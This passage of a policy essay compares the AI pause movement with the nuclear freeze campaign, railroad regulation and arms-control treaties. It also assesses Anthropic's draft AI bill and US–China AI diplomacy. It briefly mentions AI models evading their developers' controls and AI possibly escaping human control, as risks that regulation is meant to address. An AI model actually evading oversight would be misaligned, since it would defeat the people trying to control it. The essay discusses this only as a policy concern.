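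Supporters brought the freeze back in 1983, and the House debated it for 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Opponents tried to exempt the MX and other new weapons openly, but the House rejected their amendment by 226 votes to 195, as *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported. They did better with less conspicuous changes. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, summarises the final text:

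- Negotiators would decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze.
- Until both countries had ratified an agreement, the United States could keep modernising and deploying weapons to maintain its deterrent.
- Even under an agreement, it could replace old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type.

The second provision allowed much of what the House had refused to exempt by name. A late amendment from Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, would also have cancelled the freeze unless arms reductions followed within a "reasonable, specified period of time".

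The House passed the non-binding nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 on 4 May 1983. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called it largely symbolic. Both Democrats and the Republican leader in the House, Bob Michel, claimed victory, with Michel saying that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". President Reagan, who had campaigned against the freeze, called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983).

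Twenty days later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. At most 157 of its 435 members had not voted for the freeze, so at least 82 of the votes for the MX must have come from members who had also voted for the freeze.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result | Voteview entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replace the freeze with a call for negotiated reductions | Passed 204–202 | 97th Congress, House vote 590 |
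| 7 December 1982 | House | Delete $988 million for building the MX | Passed 245–176 | 97th Congress, House vote 751 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Adopt the amended freeze resolution | Passed 278–149 | 98th Congress, House vote 83 |
| 24 May 1983 | House | Release money for the MX | Passed 239–186 | 98th Congress, House vote 123 |
| 20 July 1983 | House | Remove the authorisation to buy the MX | Failed 207–220 | 98th Congress, House vote 248 |
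| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Edward Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed 58–40 | 98th Congress, Senate vote 317 |

Eighteen Republican senators thought they had struck a bargain with Reagan over the MX missile. They wrote to him on 26 May that they had supported flight tests only as a first step, and that in return they wanted a new position on arms control and a smaller missile with a single warhead, according to press cuttings in the Reagan Library. But the administration got its money before meeting those terms. Representative Les AuCoin of Oregon had warned that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently cancelled after reaching this stage of funding, and Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) reported that later votes moved the missile into production. The opposition did achieve something in 1985, when Congress limited the force to 50 missiles, half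 the number Reagan wanted.

Reagan's staff had been studying the nuclear freeze movement's vocabulary since 1982. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar quotes a memo in which James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued that the administration could not co-opt any significant part of the movement without adopting "freeze language". In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. This let him promise to end the fear of nuclear war while continuing to build weapons, and Maar thinks the campaign never recovered. When the House released the money for the MX missile, Reagan praised members for helping to "reduce the level of nuclear weapons, and strengthen the peace", according to the Reagan Library.

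Opponents who borrow a movement's language can end up having to act on it. In 1981 Reagan offered to keep new American missiles out of Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range ones. History News Network recounts that Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that this "zero option" came from protesters' banners. The administration made the offer partly to quieten the protests, and many observers expected Moscow to refuse. But in 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to a treaty on those terms, and the two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles.

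The freeze also became part of party politics. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, promised to negotiate one in a campaign brochure reproduced in Democracy in Action's *1984 Democratic Presidential Primary*. Activists now needed Mondale to win, but Maar says he never made arms control a defining issue. Reagan won the election, carrying 49 states. Meyer's *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993) argues that American institutions often weaken movements in this way. Power is divided among so many bodies that a movement can easily get a hearing from one of them, but it may then spend its energy participating without gaining control of policy.

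Wittner nevertheless thinks the campaign largely succeeded. Soon after senators proposed a freeze resolution in 1982, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev met leaders of the Western peace movement and said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. Wittner writes that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons.

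Arms reductions also had other causes. The Soviet economy was in trouble, Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons, and the deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended. Meyer still gives antinuclear campaigns some credit for slowing the arms race, and the freeze campaign probably made negotiations more attractive to Reagan.

The treaty offers the pause movement limited reassurance, because it came seven years after Forsberg's proposal, and by common estimates the Soviet arsenal grew by about 10,000 warheads in the first six of those years. Governments can dismantle warheads after building them, but if the pause movement is right about superintelligence, nobody would get a chance to undo it.

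### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The freeze campaign never created an agency that companies could try to control. As an example of such an agency, members of the group chat cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal agency set up to regulate an industry. In the 1880s American farmers, merchants and oil producers complained that railroads gave big customers secret discounts and charged more for a short journey on a line with no competition than for a long journey on a busy route. In 1887 Congress outlawed the worst of these practices, required rates to be "reasonable and just" and created the commission to enforce the law.

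Five years later, a railroad president, Charles Perkins, wanted to get rid of the commission. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised him to leave it alone. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and predicted that it would become friendlier to the railroads as it grew older. He saw the commission as a symbolic concession and expected the railroads to gain control of it.

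The historian Gabriel Kolko went further in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), arguing that the railroads had been the most important supporters of federal regulation. They had tried to keep prices up by private agreement, but some kept breaking the agreements by offering discounts. Federal law could punish those railroads, and it might also protect the industry from harsher state laws. The Elkins Act of 1903 is good evidence for Kolko's argument, because railroads helped to draft it and it strengthened the penalties for secret discounts.

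Kolko's critics point out that many railroads wanted Congress to legalise pooling, the practice of sharing out traffic or revenue among themselves, but the 1887 law banned it. Edward Purcell argued in *Ideas and Interests* (1967) that railroad managers disagreed with one another, and that merchants and other businessmen had their own reasons for wanting the law. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission later damaged the railroads. Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum rates in 1906 and to suspend rate increases in 1910. The commission then refused increases that the companies needed to cover rising costs, and investment suffered.

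These objections seriously weaken Kolko's account of how regulation began, but the commission's later history looks more like capture. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the commission's control, with the support of railroads that were losing business to trucks. For decades the commission made it hard for new trucking firms to enter the market, and it let established carriers agree on rates. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995.

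Railroads could sincerely support one regulation and fight another. Most welcomed the ban on discounts, which saved them money, and opposed government control of their rates, which could cost them a great deal. A company's general statements about regulation are therefore poor evidence of its intentions. A better test is whether a particular rule would have stopped something the company planned to do.

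### Signs of capture in 2026

The obvious test for an AI company is whether a rule could stop its next model. It also matters who chooses and pays the people who apply the rule, whether the company can abandon the rule later, and whether the company gives anything up before the law requires it.

The White House accord fails the first three tests, so it is clearly a symbolic concession. It is weaker evidence that anyone captured the pause movement, because the movement had no part in writing it. The companies and the White House responded directly to the public's alarm.

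Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to judge. Da Rui and Fournes quote an earlier statement by Anthropic that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so the company was using this language before September. The best evidence of what it meant is a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms.

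Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies and their models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

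The word "imminent" could be a loophole. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction at more than 10% within ten years. A regulator who agreed with him might still be unable to block a model, because a one-in-ten chance of disaster over a decade is not imminent in the ordinary sense. The pause movement wants governments to act on this kind of risk.

The draft also gives companies a way to influence their evaluators. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But if the developer also chooses the evaluator, it may not rehire a strict one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and could switch to a more generous agency.

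*Anthropic被曝秘密游说国会*, a report by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes two further limits on the power to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to order the suspension, and no other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The second limit would probably prevent a future administration from using other laws, such as the Defense Production Act, to halt a training run.

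Anthropic defends the bill by saying it would give the government a way to stop dangerous deployments. This argument has some force, since companies can currently release models without federal approval. A spokesperson said the company had been advocating the same proposals since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later.

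Safety advocates were furious, and within four days of Politico's report Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This counts in the company's favour, but a company that had simply been caught asking for too much would also retreat. It would be much better evidence of sincerity if the revised bill let the government act on serious risks before they became imminent and no longer let developers choose their evaluators.

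Anthropic's conduct is also ambiguous. About ten days after Amodei's call, it released Claude Opus 5.5, which Wallstreetcn described as nearly as capable as the company's existing Fable 5.1 at 40% lower cost. The release was compatible with a slowdown because it did not advance the frontier, but it helped Anthropic compete for customers, whose money can pay for the next training run.

President Trump's order that federal agencies call all AI "Super Intelligence" is an unusual case of borrowed language. Whether or not Trump intended this, an official can now say that the government has an accord on super intelligence, although the accord bans nothing. The order would not weaken a law such as the Sanders-Casar bill, since a court would apply the law's own definition.

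The evidence suggests that Anthropic wants a slower AI race on terms that protect its own position. It could be an ally on particular measures, but campaigners would be unwise to let it write them.

### What PauseAI's safeguards can prevent

PauseAI lists capture and drift among the main ways it could fail. Its national chapters run their own work but must adopt a charter, shared values and a common public position. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke, and every member signs a code of conduct. Chapters pass important press requests to the central communications director. Da Rui and Fournes call capture "reversible by design" because the central organisation can expel a captured chapter. In mid-2026, however, PauseAI did not yet control all of its chapters' websites and social media accounts.

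The other main safeguard is the single demand for a pause. Supporters who join because of jobs or copyright still campaign for a pause, and a politician can't easily satisfy the organisation with a different policy. PauseAI also tries to teach its organisers to recognise false victories. A director of its Australian chapter recalled attending a meeting of national groups and suggesting guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could use the guidelines as cover, and gave examples of businesses that had made themselves look greener than they were.

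These measures should work fairly well against a chapter that abandons the cause, or a faction that tries to take one over. But a brand licence would have been no use to the freeze campaign, which lost control of its demand through amendments on the House floor, votes on the military budget and Reagan's speeches, rather than through its local groups.

PauseAI's fixed demand gives it some protection against symbolic concessions. It can say that the accord is not a pause, and anyone can check whether the accord requires a company to stop training. The demand gives less protection against a government calling a much weaker policy a "pause", similar to what Reagan's officials hoped to do with the word "freeze".

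Loopholes are a bigger weakness, because PauseAI leaves most of the drafting to other groups. In the same discussion, da Rui acknowledged that a clear demand needs strong policy drafting, and proposed that the groups examine every serious proposal for ways to subvert it. PauseAI could strengthen this review by publishing its minimum terms for supporting a bill. For example, it could refuse any exemption for safety research above the training limit unless scientists independent of the developer approved each project. Its members would then know when to withdraw their support, even if the bill's sponsors still called it a victory.

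The charter does not prevent companies from controlling a regulator after a law has passed. Preventing this would require people who monitor the agency for years, and rules on who pays its evaluators and where its officials may work next. If the movement disbanded after winning its law, it would leave both the monitoring and the rules to the companies.

Central control also creates a risk, because a licence that lets the centre protect itself doesn't shield chapters from its decisions. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that they wanted PauseAI never again to be "one grant away from closing", and an organisation that close to closing may find it hard to refuse a large donor. Maar describes how Harold Willens, who financed much of California's freeze campaign in 1982, made decisions in Los Angeles and expected activists elsewhere to follow them. The campaign won its referendum, but it spent about $2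 million on advertising, and one activist complained that it had neglected the local networks it would need later. PauseAI France is less exposed to pressure from large donors because it has paying members.

PauseAI replies that having no movement would be riskier. Public concern about AI is growing anyway, and da Rui and Fournes expect it to find "more diffuse or more hostile outlets" if nobody organises it. Events in September 2026 support them on one point, because staying unorganised did not protect the public from capture. The pause movement was small and had little influence in Washington, yet the White House and the companies still turned the public's alarm into a voluntary accord.

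A larger movement would not necessarily have done better. Nearly three-quarters of the public supported the freeze campaign, but it got a resolution full of exemptions. Far fewer people joined the backlash against Anthropic's bill, and they got a quicker result because they had read the text and knew which clauses to attack.

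## From national politics to an international treaty

Even a pause law without loopholes would bind companies in only one country. Developers could rent computers abroad, investors could fund foreign rivals, and researchers could move. Da Rui and Fournes concede that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer", and most of the pause movement treats a national law as a step towards a treaty.

A halt in the United States alone would still gain some time. If the nearest foreign rival were nine months behind, nobody would pass the level where American developers had stopped until at least nine months later. The delay could last longer, because foreign developers learn a lot from American models. After that, the most advanced developer would be beyond the reach of American law.

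### What a treaty would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written one of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries that join would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone develop it on their territory. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so they would also have to stop work that brings it materially closer. The institute expects the United States and China to lead the coalition. The main limits are:

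- Training: nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to improve a finished one. Smaller runs, down to 10²², need monitoring.
- Chips: anyone who owns computing power greater than that of 16 H100 chips must keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Research: nobody may work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

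The training limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which stayed just under that bill's limit, would have exceeded this one by a factor of six. People could keep using existing models.

The chip limit makes the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would need more chips than the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says. Satellite images could help them find undeclared sites, as could the energy monitoring and whistleblower rewards that PauseAI proposes.

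Someone could still evade the treaty by hiding five groups of 16 H100s in different buildings and linking them over the internet. Together, those 80 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. The institute's earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), warns that such distributed training could make verification much harder, as could better algorithms. It recommends combining many imperfect checks. A single small violation might not matter much, because the leading models take far more than 10²⁴ operations, but better algorithms would steadily shrink that margin.

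The ban on research is meant to prevent this. It is also the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips. In the United States, it would probably also raise First Amendment problems.

A country that broke the rules, or refused to join, could face sanctions and lose access to AI chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre. Each member would have to assist "reasonable measures" of this kind against non-members, or at least not obstruct them. That clause might deter a small country, but enforcing it against a nuclear power would risk the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. The treaty therefore depends on the United States and China both wanting it.

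### Putnam's two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam described the difficulty of making such agreements in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A national leader bargains at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, officials and interest groups at home whose consent the leader needs. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the deals that would win approval in a leader's own country. An agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

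For example, in the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, American officials wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, partly because they doubted that the Senate would accept fewer. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three. The two sides never agreed on a number, so in 1963 they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The Senate approved that treaty by 80 votes to 19, and both countries kept testing underground.

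A small win-set can help a negotiator, because they can truthfully say that parliament would reject larger concessions. It also makes failure more likely, including what Putnam called involuntary defection, when a government signs in good faith and then loses the vote at home. Campaigners usually have more influence at the domestic table than at the international one. They can enlarge their own country's win-set by making a treaty popular, but only leaders can open negotiations.

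In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, the same share as a veto override. Even a united Democratic party would therefore again need about 11 Republicans. Public support doesn't guarantee those votes. In 1999, about four in five Americans favoured a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48.

Presidents often avoid a Senate treaty vote by making an executive agreement. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. President Trump left it, President Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. A president could also ask both chambers to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, as President Nixon did for limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, though a filibuster would now raise the Senate requirement to 60 votes. A later president can withdraw from any of these agreements, and even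 from a treaty the Senate has approved, as Trump did in 2019 with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

A president who signed an agreement would still need Congress to pass a law halting training, since export controls can do only a little. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House used these controls in June 2026 to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

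Far fewer people have a say over treaties in China. Its legislature formally ratifies them, but the Communist Party's leaders decide, after bargaining among ministries, the armed forces and state-backed industry. If Xi Jinping wanted a treaty, he could probably get it ratified. The same concentration of power leaves little room for a campaign like PauseAI's. The authorities restrict public protest, and a law in force since 2017 requires foreign non-profits to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor.

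Scientists may have a better chance than protesters of persuading China's government. Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists who met American colleagues at private conferences helped persuade their government to accept limits on missile defences. The Soviet Union allowed even less public campaigning than China does. A movement that wants to influence Beijing would therefore need people whom Chinese researchers and officials respect, even if its protests in London grew.

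### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for international safeguards. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Neither man's reported proposals included a halt.

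Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against blocs and "digital hegemony", and urged governments to promote open-source models.

The next day Trump received Xi in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Xi said AI should always remain "under human control", and that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They scheduled a follow-up exchange for November. But as Xi left on 26 September, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump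 rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he still refused.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while the Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports the adjective as "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference hardly matters, because he had often rejected both kinds of regulation.

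Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), which probably explains why it was possible. Either country can accept a channel for reporting accidents and promise to keep humans involved in major military operations without losing its place in the AI race, but a limit on training would make it lose that place. That same week, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

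China is more open to international rules than Trump is, but it doesn't support a pause. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi urged governments to encourage industry to use more AI. Open-source models would also undermine a treaty, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times.

In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham will use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks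 and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

None of those four subjects is a limit on development. The G20 also works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so the compact would probably be a statement of principles. It could still be useful if it established shared definitions or regular meetings of inspectors that a later treaty could build on.

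### Would China keep its side of a treaty?

The most common objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Campaigners reply that a treaty would bind China too, so the objection applies fully only to a unilateral halt. They add that an AI beyond anyone's control would threaten Beijing as much as Washington. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, accepts that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe. But she told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the value both place on AI for competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

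China might sign a treaty and then break it, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections. Large training runs are easier to detect than germs in a laboratory because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. This advantage would disappear if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with little hardware, so a treaty is easier to verify now than it is likely to be later.

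A mutual halt would stop the United States and China roughly where they are, with America ahead. It would not require the United States to give technology away, though Trump's argument that the leading country should not share assumes that a treaty would. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". That gap gives Beijing a reason to want a halt before it grows, and gives Washington time to negotiate.

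The same arrangement could be hard to sell in Beijing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them, and India refused to join a system it considered discriminatory. China's government, which complains of digital hegemony, would see a freeze that kept American companies permanently ahead in a similar way. Negotiators might have to offer China something in return, such as access to existing American models or an equal share in running the inspectorate. Each concession would make a treaty more acceptable to China but lose votes in the Senate.

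The objection is much weaker as an argument against asking China to agree. Nobody knows what China would accept, because no American president has proposed a verified halt. Trump's refusal rules out an agreement while he is in office, whatever China would have answered.

### Campaigns in Britain and the European Parliament

A treaty would need American and Chinese consent, but other countries can put it on the international agenda. Among campaign groups, ControlAI has been the most successful at recruiting politicians. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians, about 7% of both houses, had backed its campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The request was modest, since the Labour Party had promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto.

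In August 2025, PauseAI organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a Seoul summit promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without timely information about safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments. The letter drew attention to a real gap, but it didn't produce a legal duty to publish anything.

A year later, the prime minister was warning that humans could lose control of AI. ControlAI and PauseAI probably helped, because many politicians around him had already heard the argument. But he also had more recent reasons. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, and that the government's AI Security Institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods.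 On Schumaker's ladder, the British campaign has reached the agenda and perhaps shaped it, but it has not won a policy.

Britain has few veto points, so a government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants. The House of Lords can usually only delay it. Yet Burnham has chosen to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is partly because Britain would gain little by stopping AI development alone, which also gives the government a respectable reason to wait, perhaps indefinitely. Campaigners could respond by proposing a law that Parliament would pass now but that would take effect only once named countries adopted equivalent limits.

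PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 has produced less. Saskia Bricmont was sympathetic and Brando Benifei suggested conditional limits, but neither response has led to a proposal from the European Commission.

The Parliament could matter more at a later stage, because the EU needs its consent to join most important treaties. In 2012, after street protests across Europe, it rejected an international agreement against counterfeiting by 478 votes to 39, although the EU and most of its member states had signed it. That vote shows organised Europeans can shrink a win-set. To get a pause treaty, they would have to persuade governments to start negotiating one, which is harder.

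### The landmine treaty

Campaigners have occasionally won a treaty without the great powers. Six non-profit organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew to include hundreds of groups. At first it worked through existing United Nations talks, which required consensus and ended in 1996 without a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting every willing government back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines.

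Axworthy's invitation changed the forum as well as the timetable. Only countries that already supported a ban took full part, and a two-thirds majority could outvote objectors in the final negotiations in Oslo. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, but the conference refused, and President Clinton did not sign the treaty. China and Russia did not sign either, but 122 countries did within 14 months of the invitation.

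The treaty worked fairly well anyway. Members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and the legal trade almost ended. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 a year by 2013. Even the United States, which was not bound by the treaty, stopped using mines almost everywhere for many years. The pause movement would need similar conditions but has few of them.

| Condition | Landmines in 1997 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
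|---|---|---|
| Harm that people can see | Mines killed or maimed thousands of civilians a year | The feared catastrophe has not happened |
| Value to governments | Modest; retired American generals supported a ban | Washington and Beijing both consider AI vital |
| Opposing industry | Small makers of a cheap product | Some of the world's richest companies |
| Government sponsor | Canada offered a ban and a date | Britain offers a compact without a halt |
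| Forum | Supporters could outvote objectors | G20 members must all agree |
| Effect of a partial treaty | Every new member makes some places safer | One country outside could endanger all |

A better forum is the easiest of these conditions to meet, because Britain, or a bolder government, could invite willing countries to negotiate outside the G20. The last condition is the hardest. Clearing landmines from a field in Mozambique makes the farmer there safer even if China keeps its own mines. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as the movement believes, a treaty without the United States and China would leave that farmer no safer.

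The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is probably the closer parallel. Campaigners and smaller countries also won that one, and 122 governments voted for it. But no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it.

The landmine ban has also weakened as governments have grown more afraid. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they thought they might need mines. Fear of a rival made them reluctant to give up a weapon, just as the race with China makes American politicians reluctant to pause AI.

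Middle powers do have one source of leverage over AI that they lacked over landmines. Almost any country could make a mine, but the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan produces most of the chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. If those governments jointly refused to supply anyone who rejected inspections, they could slow both American and Chinese developers.

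Refusing to supply chips or chipmaking machines would do these countries serious harm. Chips are among their most valuable exports, ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection against their neighbours. No government in that supply chain appears to have considered refusing. A campaign in The Hague or Seoul would at least address politicians whose refusal could affect the race. Few members of the British or European parliaments have that influence.

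## How much of the failure comes from missing expertise

To persuade a Dutch minister to withhold chipmaking machines, a campaigner would need to know Dutch export law, the parties in the governing coalition and the officials who advise them. Very little of that would help with a committee in Washington. Political expertise is really a set of separate skills, each useful for a different task:

- Drafting and procedure: writing text that a court can apply, and knowing which committee will receive it and which larger bill might carry it.
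- Knowledge of members and their staff: knowing who decides in each office, what they care about and whom they trust.
- Party and donor networks: knowing the people who choose candidates, pay for campaigns and write party platforms.
- Agency practice: knowing how government departments write rules, grant licences and enforce them.
- Diplomacy: finding terms that rival governments can each accept and verify.
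- Field organising: recruiting people, training them and keeping them.

### Who has these skills

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, was one of the most serious attempts to bring such skills to AI safety. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and by January 2025 it had ten employees. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was a former product safety lawyer. One of its lobbyists, Brian Waldrip, had been legislative director for a Republican congressman from Florida, and another, Kate Forscey, had advised a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley on technology. The group closed in 2025 when it ran out of money.

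Other AI safety groups have hired similar people. Varun Krovi leads the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. He is a former congressional chief of staff who worked on the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Brad Carson of Public First is a former Democratic congressman. But the Center for AI Policy did not ask for a pause, and neither does Public First.

The groups that want a halt have mostly recruited from outside politics. MIRI's leaders are researchers, and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI spent about ten years working in deep learning. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, leads ControlAI's US work, and the group has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff there since mid-2025. ControlAI's teams all began with people who had no insider contacts and at most a few years of policy experience.

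Some of the drafting has already been done. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists three ambitious texts that Congress could use after a serious accident: the Center for AI Policy's model bill, a ControlAI draft and MIRI's treaty. The modest bills that are more likely to pass get less attention. According to ethanelasky, who works in AI safety, people involved in writing one of them were considering a licence for private evaluators of AI models. Some versions would admit only for-profit firms, or exclude any evaluator that had recently hired from an AI company. Such a clause could shut out METR, one of the most experienced evaluators. The conversations behind this account were confidential, so nobody else can check it, but a campaigner who reads only a bill's summary would miss this sort of detail.

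Party and donor networks are a bigger gap. Leicht wrote in mid-2026 that when Anthropic looked for a political group to fund, only a few established advocacy non-profits had credible political operatives in their leadership. Leicht gave no count and had a reason to stress the shortage, having written to urge donors to found more groups. The claim also concerned AI safety groups in general, so the shortage is probably worse among those that want a pause. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that money had become easier to find by October. In the same month, Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the quarter. But money alone does not fill the gap Leicht described.

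Few campaigners know much about government agencies, although *The US AI Policy Landscape*, a career guide, describes them as powerful because they implement and interpret laws. Green-Lowe pointed out in 2025 that the government had no list of the country's data centres. If it had decided to halt AI development, it would have needed months to hire technical staff and find out whom to stop. A pause group with former officials on its staff could work on that problem before any pause law passed.

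Diplomacy may be the skill that pause campaigns lack most. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, though it is building contacts there. Scientists have gone further. Chinese and Western researchers have published joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao helps to convene.

Lobbying disclosures show how small the whole effort has been. The Center for AI Policy reported spending $483,720 on lobbying between December 2023 and early 2025, according to the legislative data site Legis1. Meta spent about that much every week in 2024, based on Green-Lowe's figure of $24 million for the year. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists that year, though many worked on subjects other than AI. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported that the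 industry's spending jumped again in the third quarter of 2026.

A former employee's account, *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, blames some of this on donors. It estimates that about 2.5% of the money for AI safety, roughly $20 million of $800 million a year, went to direct lobbying. The estimate is very rough because donors do not publish every grant. It also says that funders employed four times as many academic researchers as people with a background in advocacy. Funders wanted to back experienced advocates, but few junior jobs offered that experience.

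### What the volunteers learned

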